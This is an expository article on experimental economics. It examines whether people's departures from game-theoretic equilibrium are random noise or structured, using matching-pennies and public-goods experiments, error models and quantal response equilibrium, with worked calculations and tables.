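# Are human deviations from game-theoretic equilibrium structured or random, and how can one tell?

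## What is a deviation from equilibrium, and when is it noise?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on other people's choices as well as their own. Such a situation is called a game, its participants are players, and the numbers assigned to its possible outcomes are payoffs. The field's central idea is the Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced in 1950. It is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Economists use it to predict how people will bid, bargain and compete.

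Two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation ran an experiment on the day they heard of Nash's proof, according to *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001). Their two subjects played 100 rounds of a game in which each did best, in any single round, by refusing to cooperate, yet they cooperated a fair amount. Laboratory subjects have departed from equilibrium ever since. These departures may be noise, meaning slips and lapses with no particular direction. Or they may be structured, so that someone who knew the game or the person could predict the direction of the departure. Telling which is the case requires defining both departure and noise, and both are harder to define than they look.

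### A game with one lopsided prize

One of Goeree and Holt's own experiments is a simple example of the difficulty. Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. Row picks Top or Bottom, and Column picks Left or Right. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's, in US cents.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

This is a version of matching pennies. Row wins if the two players' choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column wins if they don't. One of Row's two ways of matching pays four times as much as the other.

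A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given a player's beliefs about the others. If Row expects Left, the best response is Top. But Column's best response to Top is Right, Row's best response to Right is Bottom, and Column's best response to Bottom is Left, which makes Top the best response for Row again. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, so the equilibrium has to be in mixed strategies, where players choose among their actions with fixed probabilities.

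A player has a reason to mix only when both actions have the same expected payoff, since otherwise always taking the better one would earn more. So each player's probabilities must leave the other player indifferent. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column expects 40p + 80(1 − p) = 80 − 40p from Left and 80p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 40p from Right. These are equal when p = 1/2. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row expects 320q + 40(1 − q) = 40 + 280q from Top and 40q + 80(1 − q) = 80 − 40q from Bottom. These are equal when q = 1/8. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left one time in eight.

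The 320 enters only the second calculation, so raising Row's largest payoff changes Column's equilibrium strategy, while Row still chooses each action with probability one half. Most people find this strange, and Goeree and Holt's subjects did not play that way. Of the 25 people in Row's role, 24 chose Top.

### How laboratories run such games

Goeree and Holt recruited students from economics classes at the University of Virginia in cohorts of ten. They paid each one $6 for arriving on time plus everything the student earned, which came to about $35 for a two-hour session. The subjects played the matching-pennies game once, with an anonymous partner, after ten rounds of a different game.

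The case for one-shot play goes back to Nash, who objected that subjects in the RAND experiment were really playing "one large multi-move game". People who will meet again can reward and punish each other. But subjects who play only once have no chance to learn, so a confused subject stays confused, and the experimenter gets only one choice from each person.

Many laboratories therefore repeat the game but shuffle the pairs after every round, which is called random rematching. Others keep partners fixed, which can change the results. *Introduction to Experimental Game Theory* (Crawford, 2001) describes an experiment in which paired players each chose one of seven effort levels, and each player's payoff depended on the lower effort in the pair. With fixed partners, 12 of 14 pairs reached the best outcome within seven rounds. With reshuffled partners, efforts stayed scattered and showed no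 trend.

In matching pennies, subjects play differently under these protocols, even though the theory's prediction is the same for all of them because the game has only one equilibrium. Leng, Lian, Lien and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China*, note that Row chose the high-prize action roughly 59 to 64 percent of the time in earlier repeated experiments on similar games, against 96 percent in the one-shot game. They ran Goeree and Holt's exact game at Tsinghua University in Beijing for 50 rounds with random rematching, and their Row players' average rate of choosing that action was within three percentage points of one half. They suspect the cause is a cultural difference in how readily people take another person's point of view. But all their subjects had heard of game theory, about a third had taken a course in it, and the Row players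 who had taken a course played somewhat closer to equilibrium.

### The residual, and what luck can do to it

The classical prediction for a game is the play that standard theory prescribes. The residual is observed play minus that prediction, and it means different things for one choice, one person and a group.

The residual of a single choice is almost uninformative. If Top counts as 1 and Bottom as 0, the prediction for Row is 0.5, so every choice has a residual of plus or minus 0.5, even when the player follows the equilibrium perfectly. For one person over many rounds, the residual is that person's share of Top choices minus one half. A perfect equilibrium player would seldom have a residual of exactly zero, because over 50 rounds chance alone moves the share by about 7 percentage points either way (one standard deviation). For a group, the residual is the average over all its members.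 Goeree and Holt's Row players have a residual of +46 points on Top. Their Column players, 16 percent of whom chose Left against a predicted 12.5 percent, have a residual of +3.5 points on Left.

The first step is to account for sampling error, the chance variation in a finite sample. If 25 Row players each chose Top with probability one half, 24 or more would choose it in about one in 1.3 million experiments, so Row's deviation is real. Column's deviation could be sampling error. Four of the 25 Column players chose Left, and in equilibrium the average would be 3.1, with a standard deviation of 1.7.

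A group's average play can also match the equilibrium prediction when hardly any of its members' play does. Crawford remarks that in games of this kind aggregate frequencies are invariably much closer to the theory than individual ones. Leng and colleagues found this in Beijing, where the Row players' average was nearly perfect, although they differed widely from one another and most did not play the equilibrium mix themselves. Whether that is a deviation depends on what the equilibrium is supposed to describe. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, recalls that Nash's doctoral dissertation offered two readings. In one, rational players with full knowledge of the game and each other play it once. In the other, which Nash called mass action, players are repeatedly drawn at random from large populations and act on what they have seen of past play. If the mix describes the population, half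 the Row players could always play Top and half always play Bottom, and their play would still fit the equilibrium.

Samuelson (2004), in *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics*, asks how close to a prediction is close enough, and reports a proposal by the economist Glenn Harrison to measure deviations by the payoff they cost the player. This measure reverses the ranking of the two matching-pennies groups. Against Column players who chose Left 16 percent of the time, Top was worth 84.8 cents to Row and Bottom 73.6, so the Row group gave up less than half a cent per person despite its much larger residual. Column players faced opponents who nearly always chose Top, so Right was worth 78.4 cents to them and Left 41.6, and their tiny residual cost them almost six cents each. Row's figure is fragile, because Bottom would have been slightly the better choice if one fewer Column player had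 chosen Left. In Beijing, Column players chose Left about 27 percent of the time, which made Top much the better action, and Row players who split their choices evenly, as the equilibrium predicts, gave up nearly a fifth of what they could have earned.

### Observed play as prediction plus δ

A compact way to write all this comes from Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, a theoretical paper on why language models make poor substitutes for human subjects in strategic experiments:

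observed human play = classical prediction + δ

Here δ is another name for the residual. Teo acknowledges that it exists by construction, since any dataset in which people deviate from the prediction contains a δ. The substantive claim is that δ "is not pure independent noise" but structured, meaning that its sign and size vary with features of the situation in ways that one could, at least in principle, predict.

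Goeree and Holt's other two versions of the game show what a predictable deviation looks like. They changed only Row's top-left payoff, which left the equilibrium prediction for Row at one half. When that payoff was 320 cents, 96 percent chose Top, compared with 48 percent at 80 cents and 8 percent at 44 cents. The deviations from equilibrium were +46, −2 and −42 percentage points, and anyone told the payoff could have guessed the sign. In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford similarly describe a "predictable component" of their subjects' deviations across 16 games, which they attribute to people reasoning only a step or two ahead.

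Teo also interprets δ as a sign of limited computation, the gap between what an unlimited reasoner would work out and what a person does. This is a separate claim, because a residual can be perfectly predictable when people dislike risk or care about their partners, even if they have computed everything correctly.

### What every test takes for granted

Nobody can compute a residual without first choosing a prediction to subtract, and the choice has several parts.

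One is the theory itself. Teo's baseline is "not necessarily Nash equilibrium". It may be a refinement of Nash for games played in sequence or, where Nash looks implausible, even a model of error-prone or shallow reasoning. Allowing that last option seems a mistake, because models of shallow reasoning are accounts of limited computation, and putting one into the baseline removes from δ the limits it was meant to capture.

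Another is which equilibrium to use when a game has several. In one of Goeree and Holt's coordination games, two players earn 180 cents each if both choose High, 90 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they mismatch. Column also has a safe option worth 40 cents. In the version that pays Row 400 cents when Row chooses Low and Column takes the safe option, 64 percent of Row players chose High. The game has one equilibrium in which everyone plays High, another in which everyone plays Low, and a third in which players mix and choose High one time in three. The sign of the residual depends on which equilibrium the experimenter picks, since it is −36 points against the first, +64 against the second and +31 against the third.

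The last is utility, meaning what the players want. Experimenters pay in money and usually assume risk neutrality, which means that a player cares only about the average amount. In the matching-pennies game this assumption does not affect Row's predicted mix. Column only ever receives 40 or 80, and Goeree and Holt point out that Column's attitude to risk therefore cannot move Row's mix from one half. Column's predicted mix does depend on the assumption, because Row can receive three different amounts. If Row valued money by its square root, a common way to represent dislike of risk, the equilibrium would have Column playing Left 18 percent of the time instead of 12.5. The observed 16 percent would then lie below the prediction instead of above it. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, found that adding risk aversion to a model of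 noisy choice explained play in a variety of such games very well, with similar estimates across games.

Concern for the other player could account for more of the deviation. Suppose Column values each cent that Row receives at a tenth of a cent. To keep Column indifferent, Row must then play Top 75 percent of the time instead of 50, which accounts for more than half of the +46 without any error by either player. Leng and colleagues fitted a model with noisy choice and needed altruism of this sort to explain the Virginia students' choices, but spite to explain those of their own participants. The spite had to be six times as strong in the lopsided game as in the version with the 44-cent prize, though the same people played both within an hour. A preference that changes that much looks more like a description of the remaining deviation than an explanation of it.

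Weibull argues that an experimenter sets the rules and monetary payoffs, and that these define a game only once the players' preferences are known. The results that textbooks report as violations of equilibrium therefore reject a combination of assumptions about preferences, rationality and what players know of each other, without showing which assumption failed.

### Signs of structure, and two meanings of noise

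Teo proposes four signatures that would tell a structured δ from independent noise:

- δ depends on features of the game, such as its family, its stakes, its framing or whether the opponent is identifiable, in a regression that rejects independence at the 5 percent level.
- δ is skewed, with a skewness above 0.5 in the direction that some candidate explanation predicts.
- In repeated play, a player's choice depends on that player's previous choice, after one controls for the state of the game.
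- δ stays stable when the experimenter describes the same game in five or more different wordings.

If none of the four held in a dataset, Teo would call its residual noise. The paper proposes these tests but reports no data of its own, so the thresholds are untried. The skewness threshold needs care because play with no structure can exceed it. A Column player who follows the equilibrium exactly, choosing Left one time in eight, produces single-choice residuals with a skewness of about 2.3, well past the threshold.

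The phrase "independent noise" is a bigger problem, because the literature uses it for two different things. One is a choice error, or tremble, a random slip from the equilibrium choice that is equally likely whatever the payoffs. The player knows what to do but occasionally presses the wrong button, as often when the mistake costs three dollars as when it costs a cent.

A payoff error happens before the choice. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, model a player who adds a random disturbance to the expected payoff of each action and picks the action with the highest total. The disturbances are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning each is drawn separately from the same distribution. In the Virginia data, Top was worth 11.2 cents more to Row than Bottom, so Row would choose Bottom only when its disturbance exceeded Top's by more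 than 11.2 cents. Column's better action was worth 36.8 cents more than the other, a gap that the disturbances would reverse less often. Costly mistakes therefore happen less often than cheap ones, and as the disturbances shrink to nothing, play returns to a Nash equilibrium.

A player's beliefs can also contain errors. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, asked subjects several times, without feedback, how likely an opponent was to choose each action in games of this type. On average, a subject's answers for the same game ranged over 23 percentage points. Belief errors do not fit the i.i.d. assumption neatly, because a single wrong belief changes the apparent values of both actions. Each extra percentage point of probability that Row puts on Left adds 2.8 cents to the apparent value of Top and takes 0.4 cents from that of Bottom.

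The kind of error determines what Teo's first signature can show. Choice errors, by definition, don't depend on payoffs. Payoff errors don't either, but the choices they produce respond to every payoff in the table. An equilibrium with payoff errors is called a quantal response equilibrium, and in this game it has Row playing Top more than half the time. An experimenter who regressed the residual on the size of Row's prize would find a clear dependence, but this would not show that the errors had any structure.

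## What pattern do random errors around the equilibrium leave?

Choice errors are the simpler of the two kinds of noise because they don't depend on payoffs. In most games, they don't scatter play evenly around the equilibrium, so they don't cancel out even in a large group.

The simplest model of choice errors has one parameter, ε. With probability 1 − ε a player makes the equilibrium choice, and with probability ε the player picks at random, with every action equally likely. Suppose the actions are numbers, such as gifts or bids, that the equilibrium is g, and that the middle of the range is m. A random pick averages m, so the average residual is

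ε(m − g).

Random errors pull a group's average toward the middle of the range, and they cancel out only if the equilibrium is already there. Anyone who knows where the equilibrium is can therefore predict whether the average will be above or below it, even though the individual errors are independent.

The matching-pennies game is one of the special cases. Row's equilibrium mix is one half, the same as a random pick between two actions, so the model predicts that half the Row players choose Top whatever ε is. No value of ε makes it likely that 24 of 25 choose Top. The model fits Column's play more easily. The 16 percent who chose Left in Virginia fit an ε of about 9 percent, and the 27 percent in Beijing would require about 39 percent.

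### An equilibrium at the edge

The effect is largest when the equilibrium lies at the end of the range, as it does in the standard public-goods game. Four people each receive 20 tokens, and each token is worth one cent to a player who keeps it. The experimenter doubles every token given to the group and splits the proceeds equally, so each player, including the giver, gets half a cent. Giving a token therefore costs the giver half a cent whatever the others do, and the equilibrium is to give nothing. The group earns most when everyone gives everything.

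Suppose all the players understand this perfectly and care only about their own money, but 20 percent of their choices are random picks from 0 to 20. The average gift is 0.2 × 10 = 2 tokens. Nobody can give less than zero, so every residual is zero or positive. The residuals have a variance of 23.3 and a third central moment of 272, so their skewness is 272 / 23.3^1.5, or about 2.4.

Pure noise passes the skewness test, since its skewness of 2.4 is far above Teo's threshold of 0.5 and in the direction expected if players were generous. With enough subjects, it would also pass two of Teo's other tests, because the average residual would stay steady across different wordings of a game but vary between games, depending on where the equilibrium lies. Only the test for a link between a player's successive choices would correctly detect no structure.

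Moving the equilibrium away from the edge is the usual remedy, but it does not rescue the skewness test. The same 20 percent of random picks leave these traces when the equilibrium lies elsewhere:

| Equilibrium gift (of 20) | Average residual | Choices below equilibrium | Choices above equilibrium | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.0 | 0% | 19% | 2.4 |
| 5 | +1.0 | 5% | 14% | 2.6 |
| 9 | +0.2 | 9% | 10% | 0.9 |
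| 10 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 15 | −1.0 | 14% | 5% | −2.6 |

Skewness is no lower with the equilibrium at 5 than at 0, and it exceeds Teo's threshold even when the equilibrium is one token from the middle. But an interior equilibrium leaves room for errors on both sides. A gift below the equilibrium usually costs both the giver and the group money, so neither selfishness nor generosity can explain it. An experimenter can count such gifts to estimate how common mistakes are. The last row gives a second check, because random errors change from over-giving to under-giving once the equilibrium passes the middle, and generosity gives no reason to expect that change.

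### Public-goods games with the equilibrium inside the range

In the standard game, people give much more than nothing. In *Charitable Giving in the Laboratory*, Menietti, Recalde and Vesterlund describe a typical run in which 40 participants played 11 rounds in reshuffled groups of four with $8 each. Gifts averaged about half the money in the first round and then declined. The share who gave nothing rose from 20 percent in the first round to 70 percent in the last. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, Laury and Holt (2008) note that some giving remains even after 60 rounds, and ask whether this is merely residual noise, which can only appear as giving because no one can give less than nothing.

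Some public-goods experiments make the private account yield less for each extra token kept, so that a selfish player does best by giving some tokens and keeping the rest. In *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, Keser (1995) set the best gift at 35 percent of the endowment, regardless of what others gave. Fixed groups of four played 25 rounds. Subjects still gave significantly more than this equilibrium amount, much as they do when the equilibrium is zero, and they made the equilibrium choice only 27 percent of the time.

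The choice-error model can reproduce nearly all of this result, even though it seems to count against noise and for generosity. If 27 percent of choices were at the equilibrium, the model implies that about three quarters were random and that the average gift should have been about 46 percent of the endowment. The actual average was around 50 percent. In other experiments, reviewed by Laury and Holt, average gifts also stayed near half the endowment whether the equilibrium was 20, 25, 35 or 50 percent, which is roughly what people choosing at random would give.

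Willinger and Ziegelmeyer extended Keser's design by setting the equilibrium at 35, 50, 65 or 80 percent. According to Menietti and colleagues, participants chose the equilibrium 17, 24, 30 and 40 percent of the time, respectively. Average gifts rose with the equilibrium, and over-giving was statistically significant only at the low end. Random errors would make over-giving fade in this way, but they would also produce clear under-giving at 65 and 80 percent. A model that combined altruism with decision errors fitted the data well.

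Menietti and colleagues suspect that much of this noise came from the experiments' design. Most used quadratic payoffs, whose structure is hard to see and under which a player loses very little by giving slightly more or less than the best amount. Menietti and colleagues instead used payoffs that stay constant per token except for changes at a few marked points. In their two-person games, where the best gift was 3 tokens out of 10 (or 12, in one treatment), 70 percent of choices were at the equilibrium, and the average gift was 3.18, statistically indistinguishable from 3. The clearer payoff table cut ε by more than half, so ε is not a fixed property of people.

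The remaining errors in the same games were not uniform. In the two-person games, 11 percent of choices fell below 3, but fewer than 1 percent exceeded 7, the gift that maximised the group's earnings. If errors had been uniform, gifts of 8, 9 and 10 would have been at least as common as gifts of 0, 1 and 2.

The four-person games put the equilibrium on both sides of the middle, at 3 in one version and 7 in the other. In the low version, 50.5 percent of choices were at the equilibrium and the average gift was 4.08. A choice-error model fitted to the 50.5 percent has an ε of 0.54 and predicts an average of 4.09. The model is still wrong, because it also predicts that 15 percent of choices lie below 3, and only 1 percent did. Nearly all the choices that missed the equilibrium were above it. In the high version, 24 percent of choices were below the equilibrium, where they hurt both the giver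 and the group.

Generosity or errors that cluster around the middle of the range could have pushed contributions above the equilibrium in the low version, but only errors could have pushed them below it in the high one. Straying toward the middle reduced a player's earnings equally in both versions, which allows a rough split between the two causes. The average residual was +1.08 in the low version and −0.33 in the high one. If errors shift contributions toward the middle by the same amount in both versions, and generosity raises them by the same amount in both, errors account for about 0.7 tokens and generosity for about 0.4. The second assumption is doubtful, since a player in the high version has only two tokens left to give before further giving hurts the group. Still, the split suggests that errors produced around two thirds of the apparent generosity in the low version.

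Decision times also suggest random error. Earlier researchers found that people who decided quickly in the standard game gave more, and concluded that generosity is intuitive. In the two-sided design, fast deciders gave more than slow ones when the equilibrium was low and less when it was high. The fast deciders' choices averaged near the middle of the range in both cases, so speed was associated with mistakes rather than generosity.

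### When most of the prediction is noise

The same model has also been used to score Nash equilibrium against data. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) pooled ten published datasets, with 13,863 choices in 142 unrepeated two-player games. They scored each theory by the probability it gave to the choices people made. In 82 percent of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave probability zero to an action that at least one subject chose, so the unmodified theory gave the data probability zero. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore let each player choose uniformly at random with probability ε, and estimated ε from the data.

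If equilibrium described most people well, ε, the weight on uniform noise, would be small. But the estimates concentrated at very high values in both the pooled data and the individual datasets, so uniform noise made up well over half of the fitted model's prediction.

ε captures everything that the equilibrium gets wrong, random or not, so it doesn't measure how erratic people are. Suppose every member of a group gave exactly 10 tokens out of 20 in the standard public-goods game. The equilibrium gives that choice probability zero, so the best-fitting ε would be 1, and the model would treat their identical choices as entirely random.

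A large ε also conflicts with the model's assumption that the remaining players reason perfectly. Players in a Nash equilibrium respond optimally to opponents who never err, and Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that this makes it hard to interpret ε as a rate of random play at all. In the matching-pennies game, if ε were 0.6, Column would play Left 35 percent of the time, so Top would be worth 138 cents to Row and Bottom 66. A Row player who knew how often others err would choose Top every time instead of keeping to the equilibrium mix of one half. The 40 percent of players who are assumed to reason perfectly would therefore have to fail to account for how the other 60 percent behave.

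Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted each model to some games and tested it on others. Models in which people reason only a few steps ahead, or make an error less often when it would lower their payoff more, usually predicted play better than Nash equilibrium with errors. This is evidence that the Nash model is misspecified, because part of the deviation it attributes to noise was predictable.

But some of it may be real. In their best-performing model from the earlier literature, which combines both ideas, an estimated 32 percent of players still choose uniformly at random. They say this too could mean the model is misspecified, but they take seriously the possibility that some people do not reason strategically at all. A simpler model of limited reasoning gave an estimate of 18 percent, but the interval ran from 1 to 42 percent because the model could not distinguish players who never reason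 from players who reason and then make mistakes.

### The same trap without an opponent

This argument also applies to choices that involve no strategy. Economists measure attitudes to risk in two ways. They ask people to choose between, for example, $14 for certain and an even chance of $30, or to state the sure amount they find as good as the gamble. Someone who states less than $14 should take the $14. Since the 1970s, experimenters have found that people pick the safer option more often than their own valuations imply. Many psychologists concluded that people have no stable preferences and form new ones for each question.

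O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that noise can produce the same gap. In their model, each person has one true value for the gamble, and both the choice and the stated valuation equal that value plus a random error with mean zero. The two errors can differ in size. Suppose everyone's true value is $16 and the errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $2 in valuations and $4 in choices. Then 16 percent of valuations fall below $14, but 31 percent of people choose the $14. Their preferences are the same in both tasks, but they look more cautious when choosing because the larger error brings the share closer to one half, much as random gifts bring an average closer to the middle of the range. If the true value were $12, the gap would be reversed, with 84 percent of valuations below $14 but only 69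 percent of people choosing the $14.

Differences between people loosen the constraint further, because some people may choose an option more than half the time and others less than half. If we assume just that errors are symmetric, stable preferences rule out only a gap of more than 50 percentage points between the two shares. If we also assume that preferences are spread symmetrically and are unrelated to the errors, the test is stricter, and the two shares must lie on the same side of one half.

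O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these tests to two collections of existing data:

| | Earlier literature | Same people, both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 323 | 424 |
| Safer option more popular in choices | 72% | 80% |
| Experiments rejecting equal shares | 56% | 56% |
| Experiments rejecting stable preferences, stricter test | 20% | 12% |
| Experiments rejecting stable preferences, symmetric errors only | 3% | 0% |

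The usual test, which requires equal shares, rejects stable preferences in more than half the experiments. When errors are allowed to differ in size, 80 to 90 percent of the experiments are consistent with stable preferences, even under the stricter test.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because the stricter test permits half of all possible pairs of shares and so would miss many real changes in preference. The second collection allows sharper tests, because it records 68,448 cases in which the same person both made a choice and gave the matching valuation. One test uses people whose stated valuation was almost exactly the amount on offer. If that amount was below the group's average valuation, their true values were probably a little higher than they had stated, so fewer than half should have taken the safer option, but 55 percent did.

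In their most demanding test, O'Donoghue and colleagues sorted the data into 84 groupings, each with one valuation task and several choices that varied the amount on offer. They assumed that preferences and errors are both normally distributed, and estimated the average preference separately from choices and from valuations. The two estimates differed significantly in 77 or 82 percent of groupings, depending on the estimation method. These differences could also arise if the assumptions are wrong, and at least one assumption is doubtful because the valuations were asymmetric, with a median $2.77 above the mean.

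People were more cautious in choices than in valuations in about half the groupings and less cautious in the other half, so the differences did not follow the direction reported in the older literature. When people compared a sure amount with a gamble, they were more cautious in choices if the gamble had two possible outcomes and more cautious in valuations if it had three. When they compared two gambles, neither method showed consistently more caution.

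## Can independent errors shift play in one direction?

Choice errors leave Row at one half in the matching-pennies game, so they cannot explain why nearly all the Row players in Virginia chose Top. Payoff errors can move Row away from one half, even if every error is independent and averages zero, because a Column player who sometimes errs makes one of Row's actions better than the other.

### From payoff errors to choice probabilities

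Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, trace this way of modelling noise to psychology experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. People rarely made mistakes when the difference was large, and their answers approached an even split as the difference shrank to zero.

Payoff errors treat the expected payoff of an action like the brightness of a light. How often the worse action looks better depends on the distribution of the errors. If they are i.i.d. and follow what statisticians call the extreme-value distribution, the result is the logit formula:

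P(Top) = exp(λ × payoff of Top) / [exp(λ × payoff of Top) + exp(λ × payoff of Bottom)]

Choices depend only on the difference between the two payoffs, and the precision parameter λ sets how strongly they respond to it. With payoffs in cents and λ = 0.02, a player chooses an action that is 10 cents better 55 percent of the time and one that is 100 cents better 88 percent of the time. At λ = 0, payoffs have no influence, so the player chooses each action half the time. As λ approaches infinity, the probability of choosing the better action approaches 1, however small its advantage, which is the best response of standard theory.

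The errors need not be mistakes by the players. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) note in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the errors could come from miscalculating expected payoffs, perhaps because calculation takes effort, or from motives that the experimenter left out of the payoffs.

### The point where beliefs match play

The logit formula alone does not predict play in a game, because Row's expected payoffs depend on how often Column chooses Left, and Column's choices are noisy too. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) addressed this by defining a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in which each player responds noisily to expected payoffs that reflect the others' actual noisy play. Players have correct beliefs about each other but respond to them imperfectly. A QRE is a fixed point, meaning that if everyone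 expects this pattern of play, their noisy responses reproduce it. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has a QRE.

In the matching-pennies game, let p be the probability that Row plays Top and q the probability that Column plays Left. From the expected payoffs worked out earlier, Top is worth 320q − 40 cents more than Bottom, and Left is worth 40 − 80p cents more than Right. A logit QRE is a pair of probabilities that satisfies both of these equations:

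p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(320q − 40)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(40 − 80p)))

The equations can't be rearranged to give p and q directly, but repeated substitution finds them. Suppose λ = 0.02 and Column at first chooses at random, so q is 50 percent. Top is then worth 180 cents and Bottom 60, and the first equation has Row playing Top 92 percent of the time. Against that, Right is worth 33 cents more than Left, so the second equation lowers q to 34 percent. This makes Top less attractive, so p drops to 80 percent, which raises q to 38. The next values are 84 and 37, and after a few more rounds p and q settle at 83 percent Top and 37 percent Left. At that point Top is worth about 79 cents more than Bottom, which keeps Row at 83 percent, and Right is worth about 26 cents more than Left, which keeps Column at 37 percent.

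Other values of λ give other equilibria:

| λ (per cent of payoff in cents) | Row plays Top | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 74% | 45% |
| 0.02 | 83% | 37% |
| 0.03 | 85% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 82% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 15% |
| 1 | 52% | 12.5% |
| No errors (Nash) | 50% | 12.5% |

*S Equilibrium* (2023) describes the logit equilibria of a game as a curve that runs from random play, at λ = 0, to a Nash equilibrium as λ goes to infinity. In this game, Row plays Top with probability one half at both ends of the curve and with a higher probability everywhere in between. An experimenter who knew only that λ was positive and finite could therefore predict that Row would play Top more often than in the Nash equilibrium.

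### Whose errors move Row

Row's deviation comes from Column's errors. If only Row errs, with a precision of 0.02, the equilibrium is exactly the Nash equilibrium, with Top at 50 percent and Left at 12.5 percent. Any tendency of Row toward Top would make Column play Right every time, and Bottom would then be the better action for Row. If only Column errs, with the same precision, Row plays Top every time. Column knows this and prefers Right, but still plays Left by mistake 31 percent of the time, and Top is the better action for Row whenever that figure is above 12.5 percent. When both err, Row's own errors reduce Top from 100 percent to 83 percent.

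Errors in one player's choices change the expected payoffs of the other player's actions. The other player responds, which changes the first player's expected payoffs. In this game the responses partly offset each other, because the more Row plays Top, the more Column avoids Left. In other games they reinforce each other and move play far from the Nash equilibrium.

Goeree and colleagues describe an experiment by Monica Capra and others in which two sellers with no costs each set a price between 60 and 160. The cheaper seller sells one unit at its price. The more expensive one has to match that price and sells only a fraction of a unit. Each seller would like to be slightly cheaper than the other, so the only Nash equilibrium has both at 60, whatever the fraction is. Prices averaged about 68 when the fraction was 0.2 and 121 when it was 0.8.

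Choice errors cannot produce an average price of 121, because random prices between 60 and 160 average 110, and mixing them with the equilibrium price of 60 only lowers the average. Payoff errors can produce it, because a stray high price makes high prices more profitable for the other seller. Against a rival who charges 110, a seller earns 60 by charging 60 and 109 by charging 109. Charging 160 still earns 88 if the higher-priced seller receives 0.8 of the lower price, but only 22 if it receives 0.2. A logit QRE predicted averages of 128 and 78 in these two versions. Its λ came from an earlier experiment on a different game, so it was not fitted to these prices.

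### The model against the matching-pennies data

A λ of 0.02, chosen here for illustration and not fitted to the data, gives the following predictions for Goeree and Holt's three versions of the game:

| Row's top-left payoff | Nash: Top, Left | Logit QRE: Top, Left | Observed: Top, Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 cents | 50%, 91% | 42%, 53% | 8%, 80% |
| 80 cents | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 48%, 48% |
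| 320 cents | 50%, 12.5% | 83%, 37% | 96%, 16% |

Row plays Top more often when Row's prize is larger, which economists call the own-payoff effect. QRE predicts this effect, and in both lopsided games it also predicts the direction in which Column deviated.

It predicts the size of the shifts much less well. In the 320-cent game, the predicted probability that Row chooses Top is at most about 85 percent for any λ. That alone is not decisive, because if each of 25 people chose Top with probability 0.85, at least 24 would do so about 9 percent of the time. The 44-cent game is stronger evidence against the model. The predicted probability of Top is at least about 35 percent for any λ, and at 35 percent, 2 or fewer of 25 people would choose Top only about once in 400 experiments.

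Letting Row and Column have different precisions removes the discrepancy, but the precisions must differ greatly. In the 320-cent game, Column's choices imply a λ of about 0.045 and Row's a λ of about 0.28, six times as high. In the 44-cent game the ratio is about twelve. The experimenters had no reason to expect such a gap, since players in both roles came from the same economics classes. The assumption that beliefs are correct is more likely to be the problem. The subjects played only once, so they could not learn how often their opponents erred. Row players who expected Column to choose Left half the time, rather than the actual 16 percent, would have had much more reason to play Top in the 320-cent game.

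In the logit model, λ multiplies payoffs, so paying everyone five times as much should have the same effect as making λ five times as high. In the 320-cent game, starting from λ = 0.02, that would lower the frequency of Top from 83 to 71 percent and of Left from 37 to 15 percent. McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber tested the prediction on lopsided games of the same family in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior* (2000). They found an own-payoff effect but little support for the predicted effect of payoff size. According to Haile and colleagues, they also found that a single λ for both players did not fit, so they let λ vary across players.

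One explanation is that errors grow with the stakes. Goeree and colleagues note that an error of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision over pennies but would be common in one over hundreds of dollars. In their alternative to the logit formula, choices depend on the ratio of payoffs instead of the difference, so multiplying every payoff by the same number does not affect choices. In experiments by Susan Laury and Holt, where payoffs ranged from a few dollars to several hundred, choices did not become less variable as the stakes rose, and the ratio formula fitted better than the logit formula.

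### How errors can fit any behaviour

Fits like these made QRE popular. In 2004 Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin Kuan Chong wrote that it nearly always predicts which way play departs from equilibrium, and proposed that it replace Nash equilibrium as the standard for judging other models. Haile and colleagues then asked how much evidence a good fit provides. They proved that without further assumptions "QRE is not falsifiable in any normal form game", meaning a game in which the players choose simultaneously. For any such game, and any pattern of play in which every action has some chance of being chosen, there are payoff errors with an average of zero that make the pattern a QRE. This remains true if the errors on different actions must be independent, or if they must all have the same distribution, but not if they must satisfy both conditions.

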